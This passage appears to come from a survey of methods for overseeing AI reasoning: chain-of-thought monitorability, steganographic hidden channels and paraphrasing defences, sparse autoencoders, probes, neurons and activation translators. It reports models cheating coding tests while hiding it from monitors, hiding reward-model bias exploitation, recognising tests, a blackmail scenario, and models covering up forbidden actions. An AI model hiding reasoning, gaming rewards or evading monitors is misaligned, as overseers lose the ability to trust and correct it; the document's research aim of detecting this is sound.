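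These results make it less likely that today's models hide long reasoning in ordinary prose. They are weaker evidence about future models, because the larger model succeeded where the smaller one failed. Schulz and colleagues also tested only whether models can learn the skill, not whether they have a motive to use it or the control over their own reasoning that it would require. That control is growing in some models, though *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* reports that Google DeepMind found no increase in Gemini 4 Argon after adjusting for reasoning length.

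### Why paraphrasing shrinks a hidden channel

A hidden message needs choices that make no difference to the apparent meaning. If a sentence has four equally good wordings, the choice among them can carry log₂(4) = 2 bits, so forty such sentences can carry 80 bits. A paraphraser that takes in only the meaning and picks its own wording destroys those choices. Writing M for the hidden message, S for the apparent meaning and Z′ for the paraphrase,

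I(M; Z′) ≤ I(M; S)

The paraphrase can carry no more information about the message than the apparent meaning did. A real paraphraser is less thorough, and if it leaves one sentence in twenty unchanged, up to 4 of the 80 bits survive on average.

The formula also shows the limit of paraphrasing as a defence, because a paraphrase keeps any message carried by the meaning. A model that reviews code could hide information in which functions it discusses, their order, and how many alternatives it considers. A good paraphraser would keep all of these, since changing them would change the argument. The exceptional task in Schulz and colleagues' study was so convenient for hiding information because it allowed the same sort of arbitrary choices.

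Paraphrasing a finished chain of thought protects the next reader, but the model has already reasoned with the original words. To interfere with hidden reasoning, the developer has to replace the text as the model writes it, so that the model continues from the paraphrase. A second model must then rewrite everything the first one produces, which adds delay and roughly doubles the number of tokens. Paraphrasing will also sometimes damage details that have to be exact, as when "line 14" becomes "an early line" and the shop's model loses its place.

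*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* also recommends paraphrasing as a test. Researchers reword the chain of thought and check whether the model does worse, which would suggest that the model relied on the exact wording. A drop in performance doesn't prove that the text has a hidden meaning, though, because the paraphraser may have lost a detail or taken "the cost of the dog" literally when it was shorthand for the cost of grooming. Drift and encoding can therefore give the same result, and someone has to read the text to tell them apart.

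*A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) describes a related defence called tandem training, in which a weaker model, fixed in advance, writes some of the stronger model's tokens during training. The stronger model is rewarded only if the shared text still leads to the right answer, so writing in a style the weaker model can't continue makes a reward less likely. The stronger model became less accurate than it would otherwise have been, but remained more accurate than the weaker one. As with paraphrasing, the developer gives up some performance to stop the model from relying on exact wording that others don't understand.

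### Leaving the chain of thought out of the reward

OpenAI's researchers concluded from their experiment that models should be trained only against monitors that have access to the output but not the reasoning. The conference paper *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that this can fail in two ways. First, a model that learns to produce safe-looking outputs may generalise and make its reasoning look safe too. Second, the reasoning influences the answer, so if innocent-looking reasoning is more often followed by innocent-looking answers, rewarding those answers also reinforces that reasoning.

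In the shop, suppose the model sometimes writes "the reviewers won't look at this" before approving a change. An approval that follows this sentence is more likely to sound evasive, so the output monitor gives it a lower score. Over many rounds the sentence becomes rarer, even though the monitor was never shown it. The paper offers two mitigations that improve the trade-off. Keeping the reasoning out of the reward is still sensible, but it only weakens the pressure on the reasoning. It also doesn't prevent drift, which happens because the text isn't rewarded.

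### Training the text to be informative

A developer can train the chain of thought to reveal more, instead of protecting it from training. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) uses a test of faithfulness as a reward. The test measures how well another model, the simulator, can use the reasoning to predict the first model's answers to altered questions. In most of the experiments, the altered question leaves out a hint, such as the user's own opinion, and the simulator predicts the answer without it. When the simulator is wrong, the model rewrites its reasoning to state the hint's influence. The model then trains towards versions that lead to correct predictions and away from the originals.

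On one set of logic questions, the share of hint-influenced answers that the simulator caught rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. When asked whether it was wrong to eat a husband's last doughnut, a trained model first argued that it was, then wrote that it would "adjust my response to align with your perspective" and answered no. The training made the model more open about its deference but did not aim to make it less deferential.

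The gains were narrow. On a score that combines catches and false alarms, training brought a rise from 34% to 72% for hints in favour of an answer, but only from 53% to 57% for hints against one, though both kinds influenced the model about equally often. When the altered questions were more varied and involved no hints, the simulator's accuracy improved by about 2 percentage points. Training on one kind of alteration did not help with the other. The model seems to have learned to report a particular type of influence, which is useful if the overseer has thought of that type. The shop, for example, could have trained its model to mention authors' names only if it already suspected that they mattered.

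Anwar and colleagues tried to avoid guessing what will matter by rewarding a chain of thought for being informative about the output, whatever the output is. The model writes several chains and outputs for the same prompt, and the reward compares an output's probability under its own chain with its average probability under all the chains. Suppose the shop's model writes four reviews of the login change. The first review has a probability of 0.8 under its own chain and 0.2 under each of the other three, so the average is 0.35. The reward, before an adjustment for length, is ln(0.8 / 0.35) ≈ 0.83. If the chain were boilerplate that suited any verdict, both probabilities would be 0.35 and the reward would be zero.

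A model could cheat by inventing a private code that links chains to outputs. To discourage this, the researchers penalised changes in which outputs follow from a given chain. They also concentrated the training on the least informative chains. The training used no monitor, so the model had no particular one to learn to fool. The researchers applied the method to the two models that had learned concealment.

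| Model | Misbehaviour, before and after | Share of it that a monitor caught, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Coding model trained against a monitor | 86% → 27% | 1% → 37% |
| Customer-support model trained on documents | 56% → 25% | 40% → 93% |

The coding model also solved 49% of problems honestly, up from 11%. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the improvement, because when Anwar and colleagues simply rewarded a model for writing more, it still cheated in 64% of cases, and the monitor caught only 4% of the cheating. In a separate test, training a larger model to write shorter reasoning made it harder to monitor. They restored 56% of the lost monitorability while keeping 80% of the token savings.

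Even so, the monitor missed nearly two thirds of the coding model's remaining cheating. Anwar and colleagues say it is not yet clear whether the gains persist through further training or deliberate attempts at evasion. The reward also counts all information about the output equally, whether or not an overseer needs it.

### What a reward for legibility can reach

These experiments suggest that developers should be careful about what a reward for legible reasoning measures. Rewarding standard English can correct the vocabulary, but "the cost of the dog" is already standard English, so the reward gives a model no reason to change it. Penalising incriminating sentences removes them but may leave the behaviour unchanged. Comparing the text with what the model did gave better results, either by predicting the model's other answers or by measuring how much the text revealed about its output.

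Those comparisons also help with overseeing a system that knows more than its overseers, because they don't require anyone to know the right answer. Hase and Potts's simulator predicts what the model will say, whether or not it is true. But the simulator still has to understand the reasoning, which becomes harder as the model's arguments become more advanced. Anwar and colleagues' reward avoids this difficulty by using the model's own probabilities to judge how informative its text is, so it can give a high score to reasoning that only the model understands. The penalty on new codes doesn't fully solve this, because it compares the model with an earlier version of itself. If the meanings in that version had already drifted, the penalty helps preserve the drifted meanings.

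Training against a monitor also makes its scores ambiguous, since a good score may mean that the model behaves well or that it has learned what the monitor looks for. Anwar and colleagues could tell the difference in the coding experiment because they had programming tests that the model never saw. A developer that wants to reward legibility needs similar checks, such as a second monitor that isn't used in training and a way to check behaviour without relying on the text. Hidden tests are easy to write for short programs, but much harder for work that the overseer can't judge herself.

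## Can a model's own concepts be found inside it?

An overseer who reads only a model's text will miss whatever the model computes without writing it down. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the model's weights (the numbers that training sets) and activations (the numbers it computes as it reads an input). At the shop, they would look for the wave-through pattern in the activations while the model reads the login change, whether or not the pattern shows up in its written reasoning. They first have to decide what sort of unit a concept might be.

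### Why one neuron can serve many concepts

The obvious place to look for a concept is a neuron, a single unit in a layer that outputs one number. The "sentiment neuron" of 2017 made this look promising, but many other neurons responded to things that seemed unrelated. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) describes the most famous one, a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Neurons in language models seemed even harder to interpret. When Anthropic rated the neurons of a small model in 2023, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning that the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

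The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction that runs across several of them. Suppose a layer has two neurons and needs three concepts. It can use three directions 120 degrees apart:

login code = (1, 0)

tests = (−0.5, 0.87)

formatting = (−0.5, −0.87)

The next layer reads a concept by multiplying the activation by that concept's direction, number by number, and adding the results. If only "tests" is present, this gives 1 for tests and −0.5 for each of the others, so a network that treats negative values as zero makes no mistake. If two concepts are present, each reads as 0.5 instead of 1, so the arrangement works well only for concepts that rarely occur together. The first neuron's value alone doesn't reveal which concept is present, because it is nonzero for all three.

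### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the directions. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, describe it in two steps. An encoder turns the activation x into a list of strengths, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

f(x) = σ(Wx + b)

x̂ = f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + … + fₘ(x)·dₘ + b′

Each d is a direction in the dictionary, and each f(x) is the strength of that direction in this activation. W, b and b′ are numbers that training sets, and σ turns negative values into zero. The dictionary usually has many more entries than the activation has numbers. In a common version, training minimises

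loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + fₘ(x))

The reconstruction term measures how far the rebuilt activation is from the original. The sparsity term penalizes the sum of the strengths, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Other versions instead keep a fixed number of the largest strengths. Training requires many activations but no concept labels.

Suppose the shop's model holds x = (3.1, 3.9) while it reads the login change. The dictionary contains d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8), λ is 0.1, and b′ is zero.

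| Description of x | Rebuilt activation | Reconstruction term | Sparsity term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1·d₁ + 3.9·d₂ | (3.1, 3.9) | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 5·d₃ | (3.0, 4.0) | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

The description with one direction has the lower sum, even though it is slightly inaccurate. If d₃ is the wave-through pattern, the autoencoder has isolated it. But the sum would also be lower for d₃ if the model really kept two separate concepts, d₁ and d₂, that often occurred together. If λ were below 0.01, the description with two directions would have the lower sum. Researchers choose λ, so they have some influence over which concepts the model appears to have.

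The method spread quickly after 2023. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), reports that researchers had applied it to models with billions of parameters by mid-2024. Anthropic used it on Claude 3 Sonnet that year, and dictionaries grew to millions of entries. Some researchers hoped that a large enough dictionary would list all of a model's true concepts.

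### How a feature gets its name

The autoencoder produces directions without names. To name a feature, researchers collect the passages in which it was most active, then look for what the passages have in common or ask a language model to find it. They can then test the description by checking how well another model can use it to predict where the feature will be active.

Naming a direction brings human concepts back in. The search for directions used none, but a name has to use existing words, and whoever picks it will tend to choose a familiar idea that fits most of the examples. This is why the overseer at the shop named feature 20,930 "good code quality". Suppose 90% of the tidy changes in the shop's records came from established authors. A test on ordinary records would then support her label, because tidiness and the wave-through pattern usually occur together. A tidy change from a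 newcomer would expose the mistake, but she has little reason to look for one unless she already doubts the label.

A native concept with no human counterpart is even harder to name. Its examples may look unrelated, and the person labelling it then either names the part she recognises or sets the feature aside. Barez and colleagues count such patterns as concepts if they are distinct and reusable, but say that researchers have mostly studied concepts people readily understand. Their own survey uses "feature" for representations that correspond to human-interpretable concepts, so a search limited to features in that sense would exclude the unfamiliar ones by definition.

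A label can also be wrong because it describes only what activates a unit, not what the unit does. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports a neuron in a Llama model that pushes the model towards the word "John", both for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron is active doesn't mention John.

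Researchers can guard against this by strengthening or suppressing a feature and checking how the output changes. Barez and colleagues include such an effect in their definition of a feature. They also warn that passing this test doesn't show that the feature captures the whole concept. For example, researchers have found a direction that controls whether a model refuses a request, but the model may also represent refusal in ways nobody has found.

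### What the dictionaries leave out

To measure what a dictionary misses, researchers replace an activation with its rebuilt version and let the model carry on. They report the share of the loss recovered, where 0% is as bad as setting the activation to zero and 100% is as good as the original. Leask and colleagues give these figures for GPT-2 Small:

| Dictionary entries | Average number active at once | Loss recovered |
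|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35 | 91.5% |
| 1,536 | 40 | 94.2% |
| 12,288 | 44 | 97.1% |
| 98,304 | 44 | 98.0% |

Making the dictionary 128 times as large reduced the unrecovered share from 8.5% to 2.0%, but the last doubling reduced it by only 0.2 percentage points. Even with 98% recovered, the model can perform noticeably worse. For example, if a model's loss is 3 normally and 10 with the activation set to zero, recovering 98% of the difference gives a loss of 3.14, which raises perplexity by about 15%.

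An overseer also needs to know what a dictionary misses. Nanda, Engels and colleagues report in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that larger dictionaries capture concepts that smaller ones had left in their errors, so the errors aren't just noise.

Leask and colleagues studied this by measuring the cosine similarity between entries in the two smallest dictionaries. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Of the 1,536 entries in the larger dictionary, 657 had no close match (a similarity of at least 0.7) among the 768 entries in the smaller one. One was a feature for the phrase "make sure", whose closest matches had a similarity of only about 0.3. Adding such features to the smaller dictionary one at a time generally improved its reconstructions, so the features carried information it had lacked.

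A larger dictionary adds missing concepts, but it also merges concepts that a smaller dictionary keeps apart. If a network represents three colours and three shapes, a dictionary with six entries needs two of them to describe a blue square. A dictionary with nine entries can have one for every combination, so it can describe the blue square with a single entry, which lowers the sparsity penalty.

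Leask and colleagues found signs of this in real dictionaries by training a second autoencoder on the directions of the first. The second autoencoder split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words beginning with a capital E. To check the splits, they showed a language model the descriptions of a feature's parts and asked it to pick the right feature out of five. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

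They conclude that no single dictionary size gives a unique and complete list of basic concepts, and that researchers should choose a size to suit the task. They studied only two fairly small models and none of the very large dictionaries, but the sparsity term rewards merging at any size. This matters less for the shop than it may seem. One dictionary might have a single entry for the wave-through pattern, while another might split it into tidy formatting, a short description and a familiar author, which could even be easier to name. But the model may still use the pattern even if neither dictionary contains it.

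There can also be too many feature activations to read. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, say that even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of them, and that many features are "boring" because they concern syntax or particular words. They tried averaging the activations over a whole turn before training the autoencoder. In one example, a model asked for the highest number below 100 that does not contain a 9 wrongly answered 95. The strongest features from the ordinary method concerned digits and arithmetic, while those from the averaged method concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. An AI judge preferred the averaged features as a full description 77% of the time. However, they were worse at telling one turn from nine others, with 74% accuracy compared with 95% for the ordinary features, because averaging loses specific words.

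### When a simple probe works better

A linear probe starts with a concept that the researcher already has. She collects activations from examples with and without the concept, then trains a formula:

score = w · x + b

Here w is a direction in the activations, and a high score means the concept is probably present. If the shop's overseer suspected that authors' names mattered, she could show the model the same changes under familiar and unfamiliar names and train a probe to tell the two apart. The probe would show only that the activations contain this information. To find out whether the verdict depends on that information, she would still have to change the activations or the name and see whether the verdict changed.

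A steering vector is simpler still. The researcher subtracts the activations for one prompt from those for a contrasting prompt, then adds or removes the difference while the model runs.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. It expected a classifier built from a few readable features to work better than an ordinary probe on text unlike its training examples, but Nanda and colleagues report that this was mostly false. The team got similarly poor results when it used features to make a model forget dangerous or unwanted knowledge. Nanda and colleagues mention one counterexample, in which features seemed better than probes at detecting personal information, though the features did worse on English-only text.

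In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from the same month, Nanda said that autoencoders are good at suggesting explanations a researcher didn't expect. He said they work less well than probes and steering vectors when the researcher already knows which concept to detect or change. His team therefore gave autoencoders a lower priority without dismissing them.

A probe is accurate and takes little compute, but like a concept bottleneck, it works only for concepts that someone has already thought of. An autoencoder can find unexpected concepts, but it is less accurate, and someone still has to recognise what it finds. At the shop, it would make sense to find the suspected author concept with an autoencoder first, then monitor it with a probe.

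### The case for going back to neurons

In late 2026, several researchers argued that the field had given up on neurons too early. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped find some of the original evidence for superposition, now thinks he and others misread it. He argues that a neuron usually starts by detecting one concept and expands to related ones. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". His preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B counted each neuron's positive and negative sides separately. He estimated that about 90% of these sides had one main job and another 7% had two related jobs. He presents this as a working hypothesis, and the figures depend on what counts as one job.

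His colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) tested a similar claim on another Qwen model in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the model's expert layers, and its loss rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons. A judge that read a neuron's description could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

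Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons add to the output and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. This partly reconciles the new results with the old ones. The two prompts that activated the "John" neuron have little in common, but the neuron does the same thing for both.

If these results hold up, studying neurons directly avoids one of the main weaknesses of autoencoders, reconstruction error, because neurons are already part of the model. But random text is an easy comparison. A description such as "good code quality" would separate code reviews from recipes, but not tidy changes by newcomers from tidy changes by trusted authors. Strong activations are also the easiest to describe, and weak ones could still matter in some cases even if removing them causes only a small average loss.

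The question remains open. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026), which Anthropic published a few months earlier, still treats neurons as shared between concepts. A reply to Goodfire, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), accepts that at least some of the work should transfer to other models, but points out that outsiders can't check this on leading companies' models whose designs are secret.

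### Training a network to be simple inside

Even a perfect list of a model's concepts would not show how the model uses them. Turner and colleagues explain that a transformer's features pass information through a channel with fewer dimensions than there are features. Because of this crowding, some of the large connections that researchers calculate between features are useless or even harmful. Two features that never occur together can still look strongly connected, so an overseer might see a link between "familiar author" and "safe" that doesn't affect any of the model's verdicts.

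An ordinary transformer uses nearly all its weights. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step, until only about one in a thousand remained in the sparsest models. Each neuron then had only a few connections, which discouraged the network from spreading a concept across many neurons.

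This approach falls between constraint and discovery. The developer restricts the network's wiring but doesn't give it a list of concepts. People still have to work out afterwards what each part means.

The models learned from Python code, and the researchers tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a piece of text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could without hurting performance, and called the remaining part a circuit. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

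The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and nine connections. An early layer contains one neuron that is active for any opening quotation mark and another that is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later layer uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, so the model writes the matching mark. When the researchers disabled only the parts in such circuits, performance on the tasks dropped sharply, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

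Another circuit measured how deeply lists were nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Suppose two brackets among ten tokens give an average of 0.2, and the model closes a nested list correctly only if the average exceeds 0.1. If the same two brackets are among forty tokens, the average falls to 0.05 and the model makes a mistake. Gao and colleagues predicted this kind of failure from the circuit and confirmed it, and ordinary models of similar ability failed in the same way. A correct prediction of a failure nobody had looked for is stronger evidence of understanding than a plausible label.

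Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. For a model of fixed size, removing more weights made the circuits simpler but the model worse at predicting text. Larger models did better on both, but the researchers had not managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. They think such models are unlikely ever to match the best ordinary ones. Each of the three circuits they studied closely took about a day of a researcher's time. In harder tasks, some concepts were still spread over several shared parts.

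A use that takes less compute might be to explain an ordinary model with a sparse one. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model to match the computations of a finished ordinary model, along with "bridges" that convert activations between the two. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and carried the change across, the ordinary model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. In later work on the weights themselves, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be explained one by one, which is not true of ordinary models.

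### From complete explanations to useful clues

These difficulties and gaps led many researchers to change their goals. In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues announced that their team at Google DeepMind had stopped pursuing a complete account of how networks work. They were disappointed with their own and others' progress, and most existing methods struggled with large models that reason at length and use tools. They now choose a safety problem, try the simplest methods first and measure whether the problem gets better. They agreed that this was giving up in a strictly technical sense, but they did not think a near-complete account was necessary, though they still want some people to pursue one.

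Nanda and colleagues' main example came from Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misbehaviour on the company's existing tests had fallen to 0%, partly because it had become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers made a steering vector for this awareness from a single pair of contrasting prompts. When they subtracted it from the activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They had a very incomplete understanding of the model, and features from autoencoders had done no better than the simple vector. If the vector also carried something related to misbehaviour, subtracting it might have caused the behaviour instead of revealing it. Nanda and colleagues doubt that this happened, but say that researchers need to check for it.

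Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts, but that a complete account has proven difficult. The team now favours research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models are doing more of their thinking without writing it down, which makes reading activations more urgent. Another is that Claude and other systems have attacked real computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what a model was "thinking" at the time. The team has had more success turning activations into sentences, but it doesn't yet consider the resulting monitors reliable enough to be the main defence.

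Partial accounts have helped with other audits too. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and challenged others to discover it. Nanda and colleagues count this among the tasks where autoencoders were useful, but they add that the auditors had access to training documents, a few of which were obviously suspicious, so some of the solutions amounted to a sophisticated search. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons helped an auditor uncover behaviours that further training had hidden in a model. Evidence from the neurons also indicated that most of the tested methods for removing dangerous knowledge had only hidden it. However, neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

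A partial account of a model's concepts is more useful to an overseer if it misses different concepts at different times than if it always misses the same ones. Robert Wiblin's 2025 interview with Nanda suggests that detecting 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time would be a real help, alongside other methods. Suppose a harmful pattern shows up on three separate occasions. If the method knows the concept and its misses are independent, it has a 1 − 0.1³, or 99.9%, chance of detecting the pattern at least once. If the concept is among the 10% that the method never detects, the chance is zero however long the overseer watches. The shop can therefore act on a wave-through pattern that it finds, but it can learn little from a clean result about patterns that its methods can't detect.

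## Can a model's internal activity be translated into plain language?

Language models can already summarise a document or describe a picture, so researchers have trained them to take an activation as input and describe it in words. Such descriptions could avoid the limitations of sparse autoencoders, which find directions that have no names, and of probes, which find only what someone has thought to look for.

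### Asking a second model questions

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained oracles to handle any question a researcher might type. An oracle usually starts as a copy of the target, the model under study. Researchers put placeholder tokens in the oracle's prompt, add the target's activations at those positions, and write a question after them. At the shop, the overseer could take the activations from just before the verdict and ask, "Why does the model think this change is safe?"

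To train an oracle, researchers need questions whose answers they know. According to Anthropic's *Activation Oracles*, a summary of the same work, they told the target to act like a pirate, for example, then asked the oracle how the target would behave. They also turned labelled datasets into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a text was positive. Finally, they asked the oracle for the words just before or after an activation's position, which requires no labels. Questions of this last kind made up about 600,000 of roughly a million training examples, according to *Current activation oracles are hard to use*.

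The oracles did well at extracting secrets. In one test, the target had learned to give hints about a secret word without ever stating it. The researchers took the target's activations at the marker that opens its turn and asked the oracle for the word. Oracles matched or beat the best earlier method on three of four auditing tasks, even though they had never trained on activations from the altered models.

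But nobody knows the correct answer to the shop's question about why the model approves a change, so researchers have to train oracles on questions they can answer and hope the skill carries over. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* found that it often doesn't. When a logic puzzle lacked a key piece of information, the oracle couldn't identify what was confusing the target model. It did better at explaining why a model had abandoned a line of reasoning, but its correct answers mostly repeated nearby keywords. On topics that Chinese models censor, its answers came mainly from its own training. A later attempt, *Building better activation oracles*, made oracles easier to use but only marginally more capable.

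An oracle can also draw conclusions that the target never drew. Suppose the target's internal activity encodes several facts about a user but not her nationality. An oracle that has learned to guess nationalities may infer from those facts that she is Irish, and the overseer would mistake this for the target's own inference. The question can also prompt a false answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked an oracle about a request to bypass electronic locks, it invented an explanation about memorable brand names.

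### How a natural language autoencoder learns to translate

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, found a way to train a model to describe activations in plain language without a set of correct descriptions to learn from. They test a description by checking whether another model can rebuild the activation from it.

The natural language autoencoder has two parts, which both start as copies of the target model. The target itself doesn't change. The verbaliser receives an activation in place of one token in a fixed prompt and writes a description of under 500 tokens. The reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from, reads only the description and produces a list of numbers that should match the activation.

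At first the verbaliser writes nonsense, because it hasn't been trained to read an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore give both parts some initial training. They cut passages of text off at random points and record the target's activation at the last token. Claude Opus 4.5 then reads each passage and summarises what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point. The verbaliser learns to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to do the reverse.

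After that, the researchers drop the summaries and train both parts to minimise

loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

Here h is the original activation, z is the verbaliser's description of it, and R(z) is the reconstructor's approximation of h based on z. Standard training adjusts the reconstructor's weights to bring R(z) closer to h.

The verbaliser learns by reinforcement instead, because its output is a choice of words and the error can't be differentiated through that choice. It gets more reward for smaller errors. In the versions for open models, it writes several descriptions of the same activation and training compares them. Suppose four descriptions of an activation from the login review lead to errors of 0.30, 0.26, 0.22 and 0.22. The average is 0.25, so training makes the two with errors of 0.22 more likely and the other two less likely.

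The loss does not require the descriptions to be in English. In early experiments without the warm start, the descriptions in some runs became garbled while the reconstructions kept improving. The researchers also reduce the verbaliser's reward by a penalty based on the same KL divergence that measures language drift. Such a penalty normally grows as a model's wording moves away from what it would have written when reinforcement learning began.

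### What the reconstruction score leaves out

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the quality of the reconstruction as the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − R(z)‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

A reconstructor that ignored the description and always output the average activation, h̄, would have an FVE of 0, and a perfect one would have an FVE of 1. If always outputting h̄ gives an error of 0.60 and the autoencoder's error is 0.18, the autoencoder's FVE is 1 − 0.18/0.60 = 0.70.

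The warm start alone typically gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4, and full training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. The score grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each further gain of the same size takes several times as much training as the last.

That leaves 20% to 40% of the variance unexplained. Some of it may be exact wording or noise that the target never uses. Some may be concepts that the verbaliser can't express, or that it expresses but the reconstructor fails to use. The score doesn't distinguish between these.

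The score also doesn't measure how much each piece of information affects the model's verdict. Suppose that 98% of the variance in the shop's activations comes from what the code is about, and 2% from whether the model recognises the author. A description that covers the code perfectly but omits the author would score 0.98, even if recognising the author determines the verdict. A description can also raise its score by quoting the input, which the overseer can read for herself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw some quoting of this kind, though it didn't dominate.

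In practice, a translator's reconstruction score can improve while its descriptions become less useful. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tracked a range of test scores while training translators for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Every score rose sharply in the first 100 training steps. Over the next 400, the descriptions got worse at revealing when a book was written and how the model had solved a maths problem, even though reconstruction was still improving. They suggest that the verbaliser had replaced this information with details that helped reconstruction more.

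### What the translations have turned up

The best-known finding concerns models that suspect they are being tested but don't say so. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, Claude Opus 4.6 learns that an engineer plans to replace it and that he is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. In one run it chose not to, and its written reasoning showed no sign that it suspected a test. But a translation of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". If the translation is accurate, the run is weaker evidence of how the model would behave if it believed the situation was real.

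To measure this more widely, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues translated 50 random positions in each transcript. They counted a transcript as "aware" if an AI grader found signs of awareness in any of the translations. Anthropic reports rates of 16% on a test of destructive coding, where the model never voiced suspicion, and 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of programming problems. In conversations with real users, the rate was under 1%.

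The comparison with real users matters because a single flagged translation out of 50 is enough to flag a transcript. A grader that wrongly flagged one translation in a thousand would therefore flag about 5% of transcripts (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). The rate rose when the researchers added a steering vector for "being tested" to the model's activations and fell when they subtracted it. Rewriting the prompts of eleven tests to be more realistic never raised the rate and often lowered it, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

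This is good evidence that the translations track something related to suspicion, but the percentages aren't estimates of how often the model is suspicious. On the blackmail test, the translations revealed awareness less often than the model's own writing did. Even translations of tokens right next to an openly stated suspicion didn't mention it. An overseer therefore can't conclude much from a translation that shows no suspicion.

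In another case, the translations led researchers to a fault in the training data. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in other languages. One user mentioned vodka and got a reply in Russian, but the translations referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed the word to "champagne". The model seemed to keep representing the user as a non-native English speaker, so the researchers suspected that some training examples had prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language. They searched the data and found such examples. Because they could check the data directly, the finding doesn't depend on the translations being accurate in every detail.

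The researchers also tested whether a translation describes something the model uses. They gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it normally completed with a line ending in "rabbit". The translation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. They edited this translation, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned the original and edited versions into activations, and the researchers added the difference to the model's own activation. About half the time, the model produced a line that rhymed on "mouse" or "house". Some of the other attempts were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

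So the planned rhyme was present in the activation and affected the next line. But when the researchers replaced the whole activation with one rebuilt from the edited text, Opus 4.6 didn't change its rhyme. The direction of the edit had the right meaning, but the rebuilt activation wasn't an adequate substitute for the original. The same replacement worked on an older model, Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier research had located the planning.

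### The auditing benchmark

The most demanding test used a version of the hidden-goal experiment in which earlier auditors had relied on training documents. The target was a variant of Haiku 3.5 trained on text about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases supposedly shared by reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. Further training taught the target to exploit 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so. For example, it added chocolate to recipes because reward models supposedly gave such recipes higher scores.

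An AI agent then investigated the target. It won if it discovered the common cause, which was that the target knew of these biases and was exploiting them. Without access to the training data, agents with a natural language autoencoder won 12% to 15% of the time. Agents without one won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. Features from sparse autoencoders showed individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected them.

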